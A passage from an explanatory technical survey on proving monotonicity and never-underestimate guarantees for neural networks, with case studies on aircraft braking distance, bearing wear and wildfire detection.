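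Polo-Molina and colleagues tested LipVor on the temperature of a rod whose ends get steadily hotter, so that the temperature at every point has to rise with time. They trained a network of ten tanh units on noisy measurements. LipVor found its first counterexample after 22 iterations. After 700, it had found 36 and proved monotonicity on 66.2% of the domain. They then trained the network further using the counterexamples, and LipVor certified the retrained network after 581 iterations. The average test error fell slightly, from 0.0166 to 0.0158.

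In the worst case, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs n, as (L/ε)ⁿ. L comes from an upper bound that multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices, so it tends to be loose for deep networks. The two demonstrations had two and four inputs.

### Networks that can't violate the property

The oldest way to build monotonicity in is to forbid negative weights. *DIM* (2025) traces it to a 1993 design with one hidden layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and if no weight is negative, raising an input can't lower the sum. The activation function never decreases, so the unit's output can't fall either. The same argument applies to each later layer, including the output. The biases can have any sign, because they don't affect the direction of change.

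The designer first flips the sign of any input that should lower the output, such as friction. An input with no required direction can have first-layer weights of either sign, as long as all later weights are non-negative. To keep a weight from going negative during training, the designer can replace it with its absolute value or its square. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) favors squares because they are differentiable everywhere, which helps training converge.

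This argument doesn't depend on the size of the network. In *Neural Networks in Imandra*, Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya (2022) used a theorem prover to confirm it by induction for every fully connected network with positive weights and positive inputs. Checking that an individual network's weights are non-negative takes one pass through a file, and there is no need to run a verifier that might time out.

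Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary. The toy estimator N contains a negative weight (in 25 − v) and is monotone anyway. It happens to have an equivalent form without one:

N(v) = 4·max(v, 0) + max(v − 25, 0) − 29, for positive speeds

Not every monotone network has such a form, so the method loses expressive power. ReLU is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downward, and sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are also convex. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can therefore represent only convex functions. This does not limit a network that predicts stopping distance, which is convex in speed and friction. It does limit a network for the inverse problem, which takes the available distance and outputs the highest speed from which a car can still stop, because that speed rises more and more slowly with distance. If the network is right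 at 0 m and at 95.6 m on the dry road (0 and 30 m/s), convexity limits its output at 47.8 m to 15 m/s, although a car could stop from about 19.6 m/s.

Whether positively weighted networks can approximate any monotone function depends on the activation function. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* cites proofs that they can, while *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that they generally can't. With ReLU, these networks can only represent convex functions, but that limit doesn't apply to S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid.

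Several newer designs remove the restriction. Ma and colleagues capped the ReLU with a sigmoid curve in their cooling-plant network and connected the inputs directly to every hidden layer. Alavi and colleagues introduced Max-Monotone Networks, which can approximate any monotone function. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes two further families. Lattice networks interpolate between the entries of a learned table and constrain those entries. The other family integrates a trained network whose output is always positive, so the resulting function increases whatever the weights are.

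Lipschitz monotone networks allow negative weights but limit the network's slope. The designer scales the weights so that the slope of the network g stays between −λ and λ, where λ is a chosen limit. The final output for an input x is g(x) + λx. Adding λx raises the slope by λ, so the slope of the output is never below zero.

The network's slope also never exceeds 2λ, so the designer has to know in advance how steep the true function is. With λ = 3, an estimator for the wet road that is correct at 20 m/s (71.0 m) can reach at most 131 m at 30 m/s, which is monotone but unsafe because it is nearly 14 m short of the true distance. Polo-Molina and colleagues add that the scaling becomes severe in deep networks, and that the method can't certify an already trained network.

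### Penalties guarantee nothing

A gentler approach leaves the structure alone and adds a penalty to the training objective. Polo-Molina and colleagues use the sum of

max(0, ε − s(x))

over the training points, which is zero once the slope s is at least ε at all of them. Ma and colleagues compare pairs of inputs instead, and penalise the network if it puts their outputs in the wrong order.

Penalties encourage monotonicity only at the points where they are computed. Polo-Molina and colleagues trained the heated-rod network with the penalty from the start, and their procedure accepts a stopping point only if the penalty on the training data is zero. The network's slope was still negative in one part of the domain. They deliberately reported a bad case, and the penalised network passed certification for most of their generated datasets, but certification was needed to distinguish those cases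 from the bad one.

A penalty is therefore useful preparation for a proof. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* describes a 2020 method that goes further by alternating between training the network, searching for counterexamples with a solver, and repairing the network.

### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

Across 100 repeated tests on data from one cooling plant, Ma and colleagues found that both their non-negative network and their penalised one were more accurate than a plain network of the same size, and their results varied less. The dataset was small, and a correct constraint helps most when data is scarce.

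In recent measurements, the performance lost to monotone constraints depended heavily on the model's other inputs and on how the data were split. In Kriuk's wildfire models, constraints on the weather inputs lowered macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that weights every severity class equally) by 0.047 when the model also received the fire's location, and by 0.347 when it didn't. When training and test regions were divided into blocks of 1 degree, the constraints lowered the score by 0.046. With blocks of 10 degrees, the constrained model scored 0.014 higher, although Kriuk treats any difference below 0.022 as noise. These models were boosted decision trees, so the numbers don't transfer directly to neural networks. The argument about the other inputs still applies, because Kriuk's bound on the performance loss makes no assumption about the type of model.

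The choice of monotone network design now makes a fairly small difference to performance. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tests a design that learns a separate function for each connection, and compares it with the strongest earlier designs. The new design scored 69.6 against 69.5 on a dataset about reoffending and 65.49 against 65.47 on loan defaults, but trailed by 1.7 points on heart disease and 1.4 on chest X-rays. Such comparisons help a designer choose a monotone network, but they don't measure how much monotonicity reduces performance, because every network compared is monotone.

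### Everywhere, or only where it fails?

The main reason to build monotonicity into a network is that it makes the property easier to prove. Wurm considers this a reasonable response to the complexity result, because it replaces a hard search with a condition on the weights. The guarantee also holds in regions without training data. Some regulators want monotonicity without exceptions, and Polo-Molina and colleagues give this as the reason penalties alone are not enough for lending models.

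Vidot calls enforcing monotonicity over the whole domain "a very drastic approach". An avionics network also has to be accurate, and monotone structures can be hard to train and may perform poorly. Authorities certify the safety of the aircraft and its systems rather than the perfection of one function. If engineers know exactly where a network violates monotonicity, they can have a conventional function take over there.

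Vidot finds those regions by dividing the domain into cells and using the solver to check whether each cell contains any pair of inputs that violates the property and any pair that satisfies it. The property holds throughout a cell if no pair violates it, and fails throughout if no pair satisfies it. If a cell contains both kinds of pair, it is mixed, and the procedure splits it and repeats the checks. In Vidot's small illustration, which compares a dry runway with a wet one, the whole domain starts as one mixed cell, so the violating share lies somewhere between 0 and 100%. Splitting it into four gives three failing cells and one mixed one, which narrows the range to 75–100%. Splitting the mixed cell again narrows it to 81.25–93.75%. The share was far smaller for a real braking network (see "Monotonicity in aircraft braking, engine wear and wildfire detection").

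Monotonicity need not increase the worst error if the law really holds for the quantity in question. Any estimator can be made monotone by replacing its output at each speed with the highest output at that speed or any lower one. If the original was never wrong by more than e metres, the new estimator isn't either. Its output is at least as high as the original, so it can't be more than e too low. It also can't be more than e too high, because it equals the original output at that speed or a lower one, where the true distance is no greater. For the faulty estimator M, this holds the output at 91 m from 28 m/s upward and cuts the shortfall at 30 m/s from 8.6 to 4.6 m. The repair can only raise an estimate, which is the safe direction for a braking distance.

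With many inputs, though, finding that maximum on board could take too long, and the average error may grow even if the worst error doesn't. So Vidot's objection is strongest against restrictive structures and against laws that don't quite hold for the inputs the network receives. It also matters for an existing network that nobody wants to retrain.

To make use of located violations, the aircraft has to recognise when it is in a flagged region and have a backup that works there. Because a violation involves two inputs, the flagged region can also be larger than the dangerous one. For example, M's violating pairs include speeds from 27.2 m/s upward, but M underestimates the true distance only above about 28.8 m/s. The violating share weights every cell equally, regardless of how often aircraft operate there or how far the estimate drops. As a next step, Vidot proposes adding up the sizes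 of the drops, which would at least distinguish a violation of a few centimetres from one of a hundred metres.

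## Monotonicity in aircraft braking, engine wear and wildfire detection

Airbus, Collins Aerospace and Elbit Systems have each checked monotonicity on a network meant for real equipment. The Airbus network was small enough for a solver to cover its whole operating domain. The other two networks were much larger, and the companies checked them only around individual recorded or simulated examples.

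### A braking distance network from Airbus

Vidot tested the cell-splitting procedure from the previous section on a network from an Airbus research project. The network estimates an aircraft's braking distance from 15 inputs, two continuous and 13 discrete, and has two hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLUs. Ten of the discrete inputs describe the brakes. For each of the five modes, from normal to released, the network receives the number of brakes in that mode and the difference between the left and right sides.

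These numbers identify the two modes present on each side of the aircraft, but not which brake is in which mode. Each side therefore has 15 distinguishable states, and the aircraft has 15 × 15 = 225. If all four left brakes are normal and one becomes altered, four of the ten inputs change at once: the count of normal brakes drops to 3, the count of altered brakes rises to 1, and both left–right differences shift by one. Vidot therefore compared two copies of the network instead of checking derivatives.

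The property is that worse brakes never shorten the estimate when the other five inputs stay the same. The experts' ranking of the modes gives 10,800 pairs of brake states in which one state is worse than the other. Each box in this study combines one such pair with a range of values for the other five inputs.

After each round, the boxes where the property fails everywhere give a lower bound on the share of the space that violates it. Adding the mixed boxes, which the procedure splits in the next round, gives an upper bound.

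In the first round, each pair of brake states was a single box, with the other inputs free to take any value. The second round separated the 24 combinations of the three remaining discrete inputs. The last three rounds divided the two continuous inputs into 25, then 100, then 400 cells.

| Round | Boxes in the full grid | Lower bound on violations | Upper bound on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
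| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The whole analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop. The final grid has more than 100 million boxes, but after the first round the solver only had to examine the parts that the previous round had left mixed. Based on the percentages in the table, it examined fewer than a million boxes in all.

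The first round alone proved the property for more than 88% of the pairs, whatever the values of the other inputs. The lower bound of 0.03% corresponds to three pairs for which the network always predicts a shorter distance with the worse brakes. For the remaining 1,250 or so pairs, the network satisfies the property in some conditions and violates it in others. Vidot suggests drawing the brake states as a graph and highlighting the transitions that violate the property, so that braking experts can look for places of interest. The later rounds also make it possible to plot the difference between the two estimates against the other inputs.

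The final figure of 1.39–1.61% is a share of boxes, not the probability of a violation in flight. On an ordinary landing all four brakes are normal, and every other state is worse, so 224 of the 10,800 pairs, or about 2%, compare normal brakes with a state that involves a fault. The rest compare two states that both involve a fault, and the grid weights all pairs equally. The overall figure would be the same whether the violations filled most of the 2% that matters on a landing where a first fault appears or fell entirely outside it.

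The study also does not test the property from the running example. It checks monotonicity only across brake states, so a network could pass while predicting shorter distances for faster aircraft. Vidot proposes extending the analysis to continuous inputs by checking the sign of the derivative. In their extended 2024 version, Ducoffe and colleagues present the treatment of discrete inputs as one of the method's advantages.

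It is unclear how far the method would scale, since the two copies together contain only 118 hidden ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards. Vidot acknowledges that complete methods are mainly used on shallow networks, and suggests speeding up the solver by tightening the bounds on each unit and using the dependencies between units to rule out combinations early.

### Remaining life of aircraft bearings

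Collins Aerospace worked with a much larger estimator in ForMuLA (*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, 2023), a joint project with EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The estimator predicts the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, and ground crews can use the prediction to plan maintenance. An estimate that is too high leaves a worn bearing in service, while one that is too low leads the crew to replace a bearing that is still usable.

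The project aimed to find out what formal methods could contribute to certifying machine learning. Engineers normally measure how much of an aircraft program's code their tests exercise, and they trace each piece of code to a requirement. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins, Cofer (2023) explains that neither practice helps much with a neural network, because a test set reaches 100% coverage too easily to expose unintended behaviour and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Properties of the whole network are one way to fill that gap.

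Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, formalised two such properties for the bearing estimator, stability and monotonicity. Stability means that a small disturbance in the sensor readings doesn't cause a large change in the estimate. It is the counterpart of local robustness for a network that outputs a number instead of a class. (The vocabulary varies. Cofer uses "robustness" for behaviour near the edge of the operating domain, while VNN-COMP uses it for small disturbances around a data point.)

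Monotonicity has a physical basis here because wear doesn't reverse itself. If the readings show more damage and nothing else has changed, the estimate of remaining life shouldn't go up. But the input is a series of readings over a time window, so "monotonicity" can mean two things. Kirov and colleagues distinguish an indicator whose values move steadily in one direction during the window, which is a property of the data, from an estimate that responds monotonically to an indicator, which is a property of the network.

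Collins also turned the estimator into a public test for verifiers. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released trained networks, test data, and the procedures that generate the properties. The test first appeared in the 2022 contest. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) gives the sizes of its three networks as 5,500 to 28,000 neurons, compared with 59 hidden units in the Airbus network. Between 2 and 200 inputs can vary, depending on the property.

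The test was still in use four years later, when *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) described a script that picks random points from the test data and builds properties around them. A robustness property disturbs between 2 and 16 inputs by 5–40%. A monotonicity property covers shifts of 5–20% away from the chosen point. Other properties, which don't depend on a particular data point, require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges.

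A local monotonicity check proves much less than the Airbus analysis. Suppose two test points differ only in vibration level, which is 1.0 at the first and 1.5 at the second. A check that raises the level by up to 20% covers 1.0 to 1.2 from the first point and 1.5 to 1.8 from the second, so it does not rule out a jump in the estimated life between 1.2 and 1.5.

Kirov and colleagues started from global requirements and reduced each one to a representative set of local properties that existing tools could handle efficiently. They left for future work both evidence that this reduction is sound in practice and mathematical bounds on the error it introduces. Without these, proofs around every test point are good evidence about bearings that resemble the test data, but they guarantee nothing about a bearing that wears differently.

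Even the local checks needed both abstract interpretation, a sound but incomplete approach that includes the interval method, and falsification by simulation, which runs the network on many concrete inputs to look for a counterexample. A property remains undecided if abstract interpretation fails to prove it and simulation finds no counterexample.

Only five of the eleven tools entered in the 2022 contest attempted the bearing networks, and one of those five could search for counterexamples but not prove anything. EASA concluded from ForMuLA that formal methods can help to assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. Similarly, for the most critical functions, Cofer would begin with networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs, and he doesn't expect complex networks to meet the required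 objectives yet. EASA passed the results on to MLEAP, a larger European project on approving machine learning that included an Airbus subsidiary.

### A wildfire detector and stronger fire signals

Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem applied the same idea to images. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) studies an airborne system that uses an infrared sensor to detect new wildfires. The paper describes the system in one place as under consideration for use on aircraft and in another as already deployed.

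The system contains two networks. One picks out suspicious regions in the sensor's images. The other takes a 25 × 25 pixel crop from the current frame and the matching crop from an earlier frame without a fire, and outputs a confidence score that a fire has appeared. The system raises an alert when this score passes a threshold. Refaeli and colleagues verified the second network, which has 92,481 parameters, compared with about 1,400 in the Airbus network.

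Their first property is that the network's confidence shouldn't fall when a fire signal gets stronger. To construct the test images, they took crops from real flight recordings without fires and added a synthetic fire signal to the current frame. With a background b, a fire signal t and an intensity s, the current frame becomes

b + s·t

while the earlier frame stays as it was. The baseline is s = 1, and the strongest signal they considered was twice that, s = 2.

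The formula is linear in s, so it can serve as an extra layer at the front of the network. The combined network has a single input, s, instead of 1,250 pixel values, which makes the verification problem much smaller.

Full monotonicity would require the confidence f(s) never to fall between any two intensities. Refaeli and colleagues checked something weaker, comparing each intensity only with the baseline:

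f(s) ≥ f(1) for every s from 1 to 2

Because f(1) can be computed in advance, the check needs only one copy of the network. But a network can pass even if its confidence drops as the fire grows stronger. For example, its confidence could be 0.6 at the baseline, rise to 0.9 at s = 1.5 and fall to 0.7 at s = 2. Checking full monotonicity would take two copies, with two intensities as inputs.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, checked a property weaker than full monotonicity on 2,011 combinations of background and fire signal. It decided every case, taking under four minutes on average. The property held for 1,134 samples (56.39%) and failed for 877 (43.61%). Since full monotonicity implies the weaker property, at most 56.39% of the samples can be fully monotone.

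The wildfire figure is not directly comparable with the much lower 1.39–1.61% at Airbus, because it counts a sample as a failure if the property fails at any intensity between 1 and 2, even in only a small part of that interval. The closest Airbus equivalent is the 11.57% from the first round, which counts every pair of brake states with at least one violation. Applying Vidot's splitting procedure to the interval from 1 to 2 would show how much of it is affected.

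The count also doesn't measure the size of the drops. The two sides of the inequality are equal at s = 1, which leaves no margin there, and Refaeli and colleagues didn't include a tolerance like Vidot's ε. A fall in confidence of one part in a million would count as a violation, and rounding errors could decide some borderline cases. Organisers of the verification contest have faced the same difficulty. Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 rules put counterexamples that only work within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class.

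A violation also does not necessarily mean a missed fire. Suppose, for illustration, that the alert threshold is 0.9. If the confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the system still raises the alarm. But a sample can satisfy the property while its confidence stays below the threshold at every intensity, so the system misses the fire each time. To rule out missed fires, the property has to include the threshold.

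### Blur, and a property closer to the hazard

The second property does involve the alert threshold. A new fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its energy over 5 × 5 pixels. The shape of the spread depends on where the fire lies in the central pixel and on small manufacturing differences between sensors. Refaeli and colleagues required the confidence to stay at or above the threshold for every position within the pixel, every plausible amount of blur, and every fire intensity in the operational range.

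The researchers had already set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate the system could tolerate. They had also used repeated random simulations to find the lowest intensity the network detected satisfactorily, which became the bottom of the operational range. The verifier therefore had to confirm, for each background, a detection limit estimated through ordinary testing.

The manufacturer's blur function is a nonlinear simulation that current verifiers can't easily process, so the researchers trained a small surrogate with 18,521 parameters to imitate it and connected its output to the detector. The surrogate's errors on training and validation data were below the sensor's noise level, which makes the substitution reasonable. But nobody has proved an error bound for every position, blur and intensity, and the researchers leave verifying the surrogate to future work. A proof therefore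 covers the detector combined with the surrogate, which may differ slightly from the detector combined with the real sensor.

| Outcome | Stronger signal | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 (56%) | 548 (27%) |
| Counterexample found | 877 (44%) | 212 (11%) |
| Timeout | 0 | 1,251 (62%) |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 43.5 s |

The blur property has four inputs instead of one and was much harder to check. Each blur query ran on its own graphics processor with a four-hour limit, while each signal-strength query ran on one ordinary processor. Refaeli and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of varying inputs and the structure of the property, since the detector is the same in both cases.

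The paper gives two different totals for the blur queries. Its description of the experiment mentions 1,698 backgrounds, but its results refer to 2,011 queries, which is also the sum of the three outcomes. The reported average time over all queries, 2,188 seconds, also fits 2,011, but only if every timeout counts as zero seconds. If each timeout used its full four hours, the actual average was about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours per query.

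The 212 counterexamples are more worrying than the 877 for signal strength because each is a fire within the intended operating range that the detector would miss, if the surrogate is accurate at that point. The earlier simulations had rated the weakest of these intensities as satisfactory, so the verifier found failures that random sampling had missed or obscured by averaging.

The 1,251 timeouts are hard to interpret. The verifier found counterexamples in less than a minute on average, while successful proofs took more than two hours. This suggests that many of the undecided cases satisfy the property and needed more time, though some could contain failures in very small regions.

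Engineers on the project examine the counterexamples to find which background textures or fire signals cause the failures. They then add similar examples to the training data and retrain the network. When the solver times out, they mainly change the verification, by narrowing the input ranges or adjusting the solver's search.

Refaeli and colleagues don't report how a retrained detector performed on the same checks. Polo-Molina and colleagues obtained a proof for their heated-rod network by retraining it on counterexamples, but that network was far smaller. The wildfire team considers the method already useful for finding weaknesses, but wants verifiers to scale further before it becomes a standard part of development, because industrial networks are often larger than the team's detector.

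## Proving that a network never underestimates the braking distance

The end of the runway is a natural alert threshold for a landing aircraft. An overrun alerting system predicts where the aircraft will stop. In *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority requires such a system to compare that point with the end of the runway in real time, during the approach and on the ground, and to warn the crew of any overrun risk.

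Suppose 1,500 m of runway remain. If the aircraft needs 1,600 m and the system estimates 1,450 m, the crew gets no warning, lands, and runs off the end. If the aircraft needs 1,400 m and the system estimates 1,550 m, the crew gets a false warning and may abandon a safe landing. The overrun is much worse, although abandoning a landing wastes fuel and time, and frequent false warnings could lead crews to ignore real ones.

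EASA considers runway excursions during landing one of the two highest risk areas for large commercial aeroplanes, so it wants alerting systems on all new designs. Newly built aircraft of existing designs need them too, but FlightGlobal reported that their deadline would move from 1 January 2025 to 1 July 2026 because manufacturers were struggling to develop and certify the equipment.

For an estimator f and a reference model d, the property that addresses this hazard is

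f(x) ≥ d(x) for every input x in the operating domain

Monotonicity and never underestimating the braking distance are separate properties, and neither implies the other. An estimator that is 20 m too low everywhere can still be monotone, and an estimate that dips as speed rises can't cause an overrun as long as it never falls below the distance the aircraft needs.

This property is harder to verify than monotonicity because it involves the reference model as well as the network. A verifier can encode a small network as linear constraints, but not a computationally heavy simulation.

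### From one corner to a whole cell

Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe get around this in *Overestimation learning with guarantees* by assuming that the reference model is monotone. They divide the operating domain into cells and run the reference model only at the cells' corners.

Take the dry road and the cell from 20 to 22 m/s. The car needs 49.2 m at 20 m/s and 57.3 m at 22 m/s. Because stopping distance rises with speed, no speed in the cell needs more than 57.3 m. Now require a monotone network to output at least 57.3 m at 20 m/s. Its output can't fall as speed rises, so for every speed v in the cell

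f(v) ≥ f(20) ≥ 57.3 ≥ d(v)

The first inequality holds because the network's designers make it monotone by using non-negative weights. One run of the network confirms the second inequality, and the third comes from physics.

With several inputs, the upper corner of a cell is the combination of input values that gives the longest reference distance. If the cell also spans friction from 0.6 to 0.7, its upper corner is 22 m/s and friction 0.6, where the reference distance is 63.2 m. The network then has to output at least 63.2 m even at 20 m/s and friction 0.7, where the true distance is 49.2 m.

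Gauffriau and colleagues call the lower corner and its required value a *majoring point*. In general, pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) are majoring points for d if every non-decreasing function g with g(aᵢ) ≥ bᵢ for all i also satisfies g(x) ≥ d(x) throughout the domain. For a non-decreasing network, a finite list of comparisons therefore proves the bound for infinitely many inputs, without running a verifier.

Training has to produce a network that passes the check at every corner. The training objective penalises outputs below the required values more heavily than outputs above them, and it aims for a small margin β above each value. ReLU networks with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions, so the network uses an S-shaped activation function (tanh) instead. Gauffriau and colleagues prove that a large enough network with a steep enough activation curve meets every requirement at the optimum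 of this objective. Training may not reach the optimum, so they check the corners afterwards and train a larger network if any fails.

When the engineers can't run the reference model at new inputs, they can use a fixed dataset instead. The bound for an input is the smallest recorded value among data points that are at least as demanding in every respect. For example, with measurements at 20, 22 and 25 m/s, the bound at 21 m/s is the distance measured at 22 m/s.

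### What finer cells cost

At 20 m/s, the required 57.3 m exceeds the true distance by 8.1 m. Smaller cells reduce this excess, but the engineers need more of them. The table covers the dry road from 20 to 30 m/s. Its last column shows how many cells a six-input model would need if each input had as many divisions as speed does.

| Cell width | Excess at 20 m/s | Excess at the start of the last cell | Cells for speed alone | Cells for six inputs |
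|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 8.1 m | 10.5 m | 5 | 15,625 |
| 1 m/s | 4.0 m | 5.3 m | 10 | 1 million |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m | 2.7 m | 20 | 64 million |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | 100 | 1 trillion |

Each cell adds a requirement that training must meet, and usually another run of a slow simulation. With d inputs and cells of width ε, the number of cells grows as ε⁻ᵈ.

An adaptive version starts with one cell and repeatedly halves cells along every input. It stops splitting a cell once the reference values at its two extreme corners are close enough or the cell has reached a minimum size. On a test function with two inputs, an even grid had 22,500 points, while the adaptive method used 14,898 or 3,315 depending on its settings. The number of points still grows exponentially in the worst case. The saving would be small for stopping distance on a dry road, which rises at a fairly steady 3.9 to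 5.4 m per m/s, because no part of the range is flat enough for large cells.

A check with coarse cells can also reject a safe network. The toy estimator N from the first section never underestimates the dry-road distance, but it fails because it outputs 51 m at 20 m/s, below the required 57.3 m. It passes with 200 cells of 0.05 m/s each.

The proof would take much less computation if it used more physics. Stopping distance is convex in speed, so its curve lies below any straight line drawn between two points on or above it. N consists of two straight pieces, from 20 to 25 m/s and from 25 to 30 m/s, and lies above the true distance at all three speeds. Three comparisons therefore prove that N overestimates everywhere in the range, with an excess of less than 2 m. Much of the excess in the majoring-point method arises because it uses only the fact that distance increases with speed.

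### The price on an aircraft model

Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on the six-input aircraft code mentioned in the first section. They describe it only as a model of a complex physical phenomenon, but Ducoffe later showed the same results in the presentation on braking distance. They tested the networks on inputs drawn evenly from the whole domain:

| Network | Root-mean-square error | Test inputs overestimated | Proof |
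|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Plain, trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotone, even grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotone, adaptive cells from data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The guarantee made the typical error almost a hundred times larger. Most of the increase seems to come from the grid, because the required value exceeded the true value at the same corner by 262.7 on average. The grid has 150,000 points, which allow only about seven values per input when spread evenly over six inputs.

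Gauffriau and colleagues call the results acceptable for the application. Because of the overestimates, the aircraft sometimes doesn't take an action that would have been safe, but it never takes an unsafe one. The paper doesn't report how often safe actions are missed, which would be a more useful measure of the overestimates' effect. It also doesn't give the unit of the output.

A table of the cell bounds would also guarantee an overestimate, and a tighter one. In a test with one input, the table had a typical error of 0.10, compared with 0.23 for the monotone network trained on the same kind of grid. The network's advantage is that it needs only about a tenth as much memory as the dataset.

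Ducoffe also describes a check that doesn't require a monotone network. The reference value at a cell's upper corner still bounds the physical braking distance, and a verifier uses linear bounds to bound the network's lowest output in that cell from below. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the cell further without rerunning the reference model. The method works with smooth activation functions such as softsign, which is common in avionics software, and it bounds the network's error from both sides. In Ducoffe's example, it showed that the network was highly conservative, so the engineers could lower its estimates and keep the guarantee.

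### Shifting every estimate upward

The plain network in the table had a typical error of only 3.3, so adding 33 to every output would have removed the underestimate on at least 99% of the test inputs, with about a tenth of the penalty of the proof. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) developed this idea into a statistical guarantee in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates*. They call a surrogate safe if it overestimates the reference model with high probability, instead of always.

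The procedure is to train a surrogate, run it on a separate calibration set, and find its largest underestimate. Adding that amount to every output removes every underestimate on that set. The remaining question is how often the shifted surrogate will underestimate on new inputs.

Ducoffe's braking distance example used 181,000 calibration inputs. If the chosen shift leaves a probability ε of underestimating, the probability that all 181,000 inputs missed the cases where it fails is (1 − ε)^181,000. Setting this to one in a billion gives a rough estimate of 1.1 in 10,000 for ε. Ducoffe and colleagues used a Bernstein inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency can differ from the true probability, in a form that holds for all possible shifts at once. Their bound is 4 in 10,000 at the same failure level.

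The one in a billion is the chance of drawing a calibration set so unrepresentative that the bound is false. The chance of underestimating on a new input may be as high as 4 in 10,000, which would allow 400 underestimates in a million landings. The shifted surrogates did better on 181,000 test inputs, where Ducoffe estimates the rate at no more than 1 in 100,000.

Before the shift, the surrogates underestimated the braking distance on 53–55% of the test inputs. Training one of them with a heavier penalty for underestimates hardly helped. The typical error was about 2.3, and the shift raised it to between 10 and 12. The error rose least with a third training objective, which includes an estimate of the eventual shift so that the network learns to avoid extreme underestimates. Shifting seems to add far less error than majoring points here, although the two experiments used different datasets.

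The statistical guarantee requires no assumption about the physics or the network, but it does assume that the calibration inputs are independent samples from the same distribution as the inputs the aircraft will encounter. If flooded runways make up 3 in 10,000 of that distribution, a surrogate could underestimate the braking distance on every one of them and still satisfy the bound. That may be tolerable averaged over all landings, but it gives no assurance to a crew landing on a flooded runway.

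Sampling evenly from the whole domain doesn't solve this. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities want the domain to be larger than the range of conditions aircraft actually meet. If real landings occupied only 1% of the domain, a failure rate of 4 in 10,000 over the whole domain could mean that the network fails in 4% of real landings. A proof for every input avoids this problem because it covers every part of the domain.

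Some later methods relax the assumption. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends high-probability bounds to cases where the inputs in use are distributed differently from the calibration inputs. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) does something similar for predictions of a system's future states, by widening the predicted region to allow for the surrogate's error. Both kinds of method still require some knowledge of how the conditions will change.

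### Physics as a premise of the proof

The methods in the earlier sections used physics to define the property to check, and a mistake in the physics often produced a counterexample that an engineer could examine. The majoring-point method uses physics as part of the proof, so if the physics is wrong, every check can pass even though the conclusion is false.

Suppose a car has an emergency braking system that switches on at 21 m/s and halves the reaction time to 0.5 s. At 22 m/s the car stops in 46.3 m, less than the 49.2 m it needs at 20 m/s, where the system is off. An engineer who assumes that distance rises with speed will require only 46.3 m at the bottom of the cell from 20 to 22 m/s. A network that outputs 47 m throughout the cell passes, but just below 21 m/s the car needs about 53 m, so the network's output is about 6 m too short.

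Splitting the domain at 21 m/s would fix this, but only once someone knows about the switch. Gauffriau and colleagues also suggest transforming the inputs into features in which the function is monotone. Sampling the reference model can reveal that an assumption is false but can't prove it true.

The reference model can also be wrong even when it is monotone. The aquaplaning car from "Where derivations go wrong" needs about 390 m to stop from 30 m/s. A network built on the dry-road formula would provably output at least 95.6 m at that speed, but this bound is nearly 300 m less than the car needs. Statistical calibration has the same limitation, because it compares the surrogate with the reference model, not with real landings.

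A monotone network makes uncertain inputs easier to handle. If friction is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, running the network at 0.4 gives an estimate that is safe for the whole interval.

### Later ways to bound the error

Several later methods bound a surrogate's error without assuming that the physics is monotone. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on how far a network can deviate from known equations of motion in either direction. If the error never exceeds e, adding e to every output ensures that the result is never an underestimate. The method needs the equations, which a black-box simulation doesn't provide.

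*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) describes surrogates trained to keep e small by minimising their largest error instead of their average error. The guarantee depends on an optimiser finding the true maximum of the error, and the paper warns that this may limit the method to small problems. If the optimiser misses the worst input, e would be too small and the shifted surrogate would underestimate at that input.

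For a fuel gauge, the dangerous error is an overestimate of the remaining fuel. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) examines a fuel-gauge network by dividing the conditions into 7,488 cells and using a solver to find the largest error in each. Subtracting that error from the reading would give a safe estimate. The cells are independent, so the solver can process them in parallel. The paper measures the error against lookup tables from a computer model of the tank, which it treats as ground truth, so an error in the tank's modelled shape would carry over into the result.

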